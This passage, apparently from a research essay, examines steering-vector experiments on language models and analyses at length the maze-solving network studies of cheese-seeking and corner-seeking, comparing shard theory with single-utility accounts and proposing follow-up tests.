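As with other steering vectors, adding $v$ should strengthen the trait and subtracting it should weaken it. If subtracting one vector reduced only flattery and subtracting another reduced only pessimism, the two traits would show a double dissociation.

Most of the available evidence comes from adding vectors, which doesn't show whether a model can lose a trait it already has. In their survey of 53 traits, Zeng and colleagues found that two models already strongly expressed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity. Adding the vectors for these traits raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. Subtracting the curiosity vector would show whether a model could lose its curiosity and remain resourceful.

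In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tested whether five vectors from a related method had separate effects. The model was a version of Qwen 3.5 that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| Vector added | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|
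| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 (tool use) |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 (autonomy) |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 (autonomy) |
| Risk-taking | +0.40 | +1.29 (autonomy) |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 (tool use) |

Every vector changed some other trait more than its own. Yap concludes that all five mainly affect the same tendency, to act independently instead of asking the user. But the measure of autonomy exaggerates this result, because any run in which the model never asks for help scores as autonomous, even if the model does nothing. With the autonomy vector at five times its basic strength, the model stopped using tools and so scored as perfectly autonomous. Yap found that the persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions. Their large effects on autonomy may therefore result from general damage to the model.

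The vectors also had some distinct effects. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, 88 per cent were web searches. A single score for independence would not show this difference.

The similarity between two vectors does not reliably predict whether their effects will be separate. Yap's vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with similarities no higher than 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical, but their effects overlapped. Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors, yet adding the "nervous" vector mainly raised nervousness, with a smaller effect on carelessness. Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour to check whether they have changed only one trait.

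For a model that advises shoppers, researchers could subtract a thrift vector and then a quality vector, and measure how much weight the model gives to price and to quality after each subtraction. They should also state the shopper's budget in the prompt and ask the model to identify the cheapest beer and the best one. If it still answers both questions correctly but gives less weight to price after one intervention and less to quality after the other, it has kept its abilities and lost one disposition at a time.

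## A trained maze agent tested against both accounts

Researchers have run only one or two of these tests on most agents, but they have run more on the network that steers a mouse through mazes. Mini and colleagues recorded its choices in thousands of mazes, then altered its internal activity to change how strongly it pursued the cheese and the corner. They concluded that the network has several goals whose influence depends on context. Their results count against the simplest single-goal account but may be consistent with a slightly more complicated one.

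### Training and predictions

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, which differed in how far from the top-right corner the cheese could appear during training. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five region. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture alone. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

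The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In training, the routes to the cheese and the corner almost always split inside the five-by-five region, so heading for either meant the same moves until the last few steps. Moving the cheese outside that region made the routes split earlier.

Team members wrote down predictions as they worked. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing any results, the team invited readers to make predictions too. It asked them to divide their confidence among three possibilities: the network plans towards a single objective, has several goals activated by context, or has something stranger than either. It also asked which of ten distances would affect the mouse's choice. Readers also estimated how far the team could reduce cheese-seeking by editing the network without greatly reducing visits to the corner.

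Some questions were about what the team would conclude, such as whether it would find one part of the network pursuing cheese and another pursuing the corner. A reader who knew that the team favoured shard theory could have guessed the answer without knowing anything about the network. The questions about distances were better tests because their answers depended less on interpretation.

### Predicting the choice at the fork

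The team ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the two routes separated. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so an observer who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives the log-odds of reaching the cheese from features of the maze. Three distances were enough to predict 82.4 per cent of outcomes in mazes left out of the fitting:

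- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

The improvement from 71.4 to 82.4 per cent doesn't favour either account. Mini and colleagues take the network's predictability as evidence that its goals depend on context, since nobody could predict a network that picked its goal at random. But a mouse with one goal would be predictable too. If it discounts rewards by the number of steps needed to reach them, that number should help an observer predict its choice. To separate the two accounts, the team needed to show that the choice also depends on something a single goal would ignore.

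The regression also predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the fork. Suppose the mouse always sets out for the cheese but has a 2 per cent chance at each step of going astray for good. It would reach cheese 10 steps away 82 per cent of the time and cheese 30 steps away only 55 per cent. To check for this, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese, so the number of steps does seem to affect its choice.

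### Straight-line distance

A mouse that compares fixed, discounted values should consider only the number of steps to the cheese, so an effect of straight-line distance would be evidence against that account. The team found only weak signs of this effect after controlling for steps. The table gives the regression's accuracy with each distance left out in turn.

| Distances used | Correct predictions (%) |
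|---|---|
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7 |

Each test set contained about 1,050 mazes, so leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork cost only about seven correct predictions.

The two distances from the fork are hard to separate because they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.886. Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor,

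$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one predictor that the others explain. It was about 4.6 for both distances, slightly above the level of 4 that the team treats as a warning. This makes the margin of error on each effect about twice as large as it would be if the predictors were unrelated.

The team also repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, reports in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) that dropping the straight-line distance from the fork did not reduce accuracy in that batch. The team's paper omits this result and reports only that the conclusions held.

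Results from 13 of the networks, each tested in about 550 mazes, are also mixed. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the path to it took more steps. A greater straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese also made the mouse less likely to reach it in nine networks, but made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

Even a reliable effect could come from poor estimates of path length. The network's layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, so it may be bad at tracing long, winding routes. Researchers could test this by training a probe, a simple formula that estimates one quantity from a network's activations, to recover the number of steps. If a probe could recover the straight-line distance but not the number of steps, it would be more plausible that the agent has a single goal and estimates path length poorly.

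The distance from the cheese to the corner is better evidence against fixed values, because leaving it out lowered prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another, it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A mouse that valued every piece of cheese equally should have been more willing to make the shorter detour, but this one made only the longer one, as shard theory predicts.

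But one result that the team set aside fits a discounting mouse rather well. When Grietzer added the number of steps between the cheese and the corner to the regression, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, and a longer route between them made the mouse more likely to reach the cheese. He distrusted this result because the distance has the opposite effect when it is the only variable, and he saw no intuitive reason why a longer route would help.

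The layout of the mazes suggests a reason. The mazes have no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the fork. Its length is $d_C+d_K$, where $d_C$ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese and $d_K$ is the number from the fork to the corner. The regression already included $d_C$, so a longer route at a given $d_C$ means a larger $d_K$, and a discounting mouse should choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther away. Used alone, a longer route predicts that the mouse will choose the cheese less often, because the route also tends to be longer when the cheese is far from the fork. These distances are all closely related, so the result is only suggestive, but the gain in accuracy is more than twice that from the straight-line distance from the fork.

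### Adding and subtracting vectors

The team also tried to change the mouse's choices by editing the network. To make a cheese vector, they recorded the network's activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, removed the cheese, recorded them again and took the difference. Subtracting this vector at every step lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Random vectors of similar size made the mouse move incoherently, so the effect was not just a general disturbance. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect.

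The corner vector came from comparing a maze with a version edited to open a path to the extreme top-right corner. This vector had the reverse asymmetry. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely.

Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Turner describes the resulting control over the network's goals as "limited but substantial". The paper illustrates the combination in an example maze but doesn't report how often it worked across many mazes. Even if it always worked, additive effects would not show how many goals the network has.

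The asymmetries are more informative, because they rule out a simple sum of drives in which each vector raises or lowers one drive by a fixed amount. Suppose the log-odds of turning towards the cheese equal the strength of a cheese drive minus the strength of a corner drive. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is about 4.9 in log-odds, so adding the vector should raise the log-odds by the same amount and take the probability from 0.81 to about 0.998. These figures are rough, since they treat the median as if it came from a single maze, but the predicted rise is large enough to notice. Adding the vector had no effect, and the choice of scale can't explain this, because an effect of zero is zero on every scale.

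A network could still have two drives if the cheese drive reaches its full strength as soon as cheese is visible. But the asymmetry can also be explained without any change in the mouse's goals or drives.

### Seeing cheese and wanting it

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the network. The mouse would then have no reason to go to the cheese, and strengthening the signal would make no difference if the mouse could already see it clearly. If this is right, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that it did work, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector also had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese in some mazes, but not in others.

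A similar explanation may apply to the corner vector. Adding it might make the network respond as if a path led to the extreme corner. If the maze has no such path, subtracting the vector would have nothing to remove.

Another experiment tested what the network's activity represents. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations, and 11 of them seemed to track the position of the cheese. The team replaced the activity in these 11 with activity from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. These 11 channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information that affects the choice.

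In the paper's examples, the mouse responded to the borrowed position much as it would to real cheese. It went there if the position was near the top-right corner and ignored it if the position was far away. We would expect this from a mouse that wanted the same things as before but had received false information about where the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues could draw the mouse to a chosen place by raising a single activation out of 32,768, though this worked less reliably away from the route to the corner. In the discussion of their online write-up, a reader asked why they described the channel containing this activation as part of the network's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations such as tracking a location. That seems right, but it doesn't help to choose between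 the two accounts, because a mouse with one goal would also have to track the cheese.

They also replied that different channels seem to increase cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. This would be better evidence of separate drives, but the team had not yet worked out how the rest of the network uses those channels.

Other work on these mazes shows that the way an agent detects objects can look like a preference between them. When Langosco and colleagues gave agents a choice between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape, the agents seemed to prefer colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They attribute the apparent preference to agents learning to detect the goal through one colour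 channel of the image, and which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary.

To show that an edit weakens a drive, researchers could confirm with a probe on later layers that the edited network still locates the cheese, then measure how many extra steps the mouse will take to reach it.

### A utility function that might fit

Grietzer and Turner think that a group of context-dependent parts describes the mouse more naturally than a utility function does. But Peli Grietzer's post also sketches a single utility function that might explain the two strongest effects, those of the steps from the fork to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. It makes four assumptions:

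- On every turn, the mouse gains more value the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant amount.
- The mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.
- It discounts value that comes later.

Suppose a turn spent $d$ squares from the corner is worth $1/(1+d)$, and being on the cheese adds 0.7. Staying in the corner is worth 1 per turn. Staying on cheese one square from the corner is worth $0.5+0.7=1.2$ per turn, but if the cheese is nine squares from the corner, that falls to $0.1+0.7=0.8$. If the cheese and the corner are equally easy to reach, the mouse should choose the cheese in the first case and the corner in the second. Discounting makes it less willing to go to cheese that is many steps away. The third assumption also matters, because a mouse that knew the episode would end would expect only one turn on the cheese.

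In the post, the team doubts that such a function would predict the mouse's choices accurately, but writes that models of this kind "deserve a fair shot". The team didn't report fitting one. The function would need only about three adjustable numbers (the value of the cheese, the discount factor and the amount of noise), while the regression on three distances uses four. Researchers could fit both to half of the mazes and compare their predictions for the other half.

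Grietzer suspects that the mouse's priorities change as it moves, and researchers could test this too. Choices at the fork aren't enough to test it, because they show only one moment in each maze. A mouse with a fixed utility function and a constant discount rate should keep to its plan unless it makes a random error. If it sets off towards the cheese, every step brings the cheese closer and takes the corner farther away, so it has no reason to turn back.

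The network has no memory, so researchers can place the mouse on any square and read off the probability of each move. If the mouse tended to head from the fork towards the cheese but turn back from squares further along the same route, a fixed utility function over its position in the maze could not easily explain the behaviour. Poor distance estimates could still cause this, so the researchers would need the probe for path length here too.

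### Goals other than cheese and corner

At first, the team expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and treated other behaviour as an exception. They later called this a mistake. In several mazes, the mouse ignored the cheese but stopped well below the top-right region. They still think the network has some kind of top-right goal, but now describe its goals as richer than "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner".

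Neither a fixed value for the corner nor a drive towards it can explain why the mouse stops before it gets there, so both simple accounts have a problem. Adding a new drive for each unexpected stopping place would make the competing-drives account loose.

A follow-up study in 2024 tested the same network in a maze with no internal walls. With no cheese present, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when near an edge or another corner, and its moves in the middle had no consistent direction. A general drive towards the top-right corner should have drawn it there from every square. When the researchers added cheese, the mouse moved decisively towards it from nearby squares, but its moves from distant squares hardly changed.

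The follow-up also used probes to check whether the network failed to detect distant cheese. In most layers, the probes could tell perfectly whether cheese was present, wherever the mouse and the cheese were. So the network's activity contained this information even when the cheese had little influence on the mouse's moves.

We would expect this if being close to cheese activates a cheese drive, but steep discounting could also produce it. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, cheese two steps away keeps 64 per cent of its value and cheese 20 steps away keeps about 1 per cent. An empty maze also can't separate the effect of straight-line distance from that of the number of steps, because nothing blocks the direct route. Adding one long wall beside the cheese would help, because squares just behind the wall would be near the cheese but many steps away. The mouse may also have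 moved aimlessly in the middle because it was unfamiliar with empty mazes, having trained only in mazes full of walls.

### Whether stronger agents would just find the cheese

In the discussion of Peli Grietzer's post, one reader argued that the network was too weak to provide much evidence about more capable agents. The reader predicted that as agents improve, describing them as cheese-finders will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. A member of the team replied that the network was already strong for its task. It almost always found the cheese in training, and Langosco and colleagues had trained a version with a quarter as many channels per layer that also learned the task.

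The reader proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. During training, the cheese would again appear only near the corner. The reader offered even odds that the agent would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes, and gave it about a one in five chance of exceeding 99 per cent. The team member said that a result above 90 per cent would be somewhat surprising and one above 99 per cent very surprising.

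They disagreed less about training. The reader predicted that the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15-by-15 region would find the cheese in more than 95 per cent of test mazes, and the team member agreed that the original results supported this. Even that network occasionally went elsewhere. The team member also thought placing the cheese at 25 random squares throughout the maze during training might produce a network closer to a general cheese-seeker.

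No one appears to have published the DreamerV3 experiment, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full set of maze tests on another kind of reinforcement learner. The evidence therefore comes from small networks that all share one design.

An agent that always reached the cheese would not be proof of a single goal either, because it might have a second drive that never wins. A better experiment would give a stronger agent two equally valuable rewards, such as cheese and fruit, and train it in mazes where cheese is usually in the upper half and fruit in the lower half. Researchers would then test it with both rewards in the same half, varying how many steps away each one is. An agent with one goal should take the closer reward, while shard theory predicts that the agent will accept a longer route for cheese in the upper half and for fruit in the lower half. To check that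 the agent isn't just better at spotting each reward in its usual place, the researchers could offer one reward at a time and confirm that it finds both equally well in either half.
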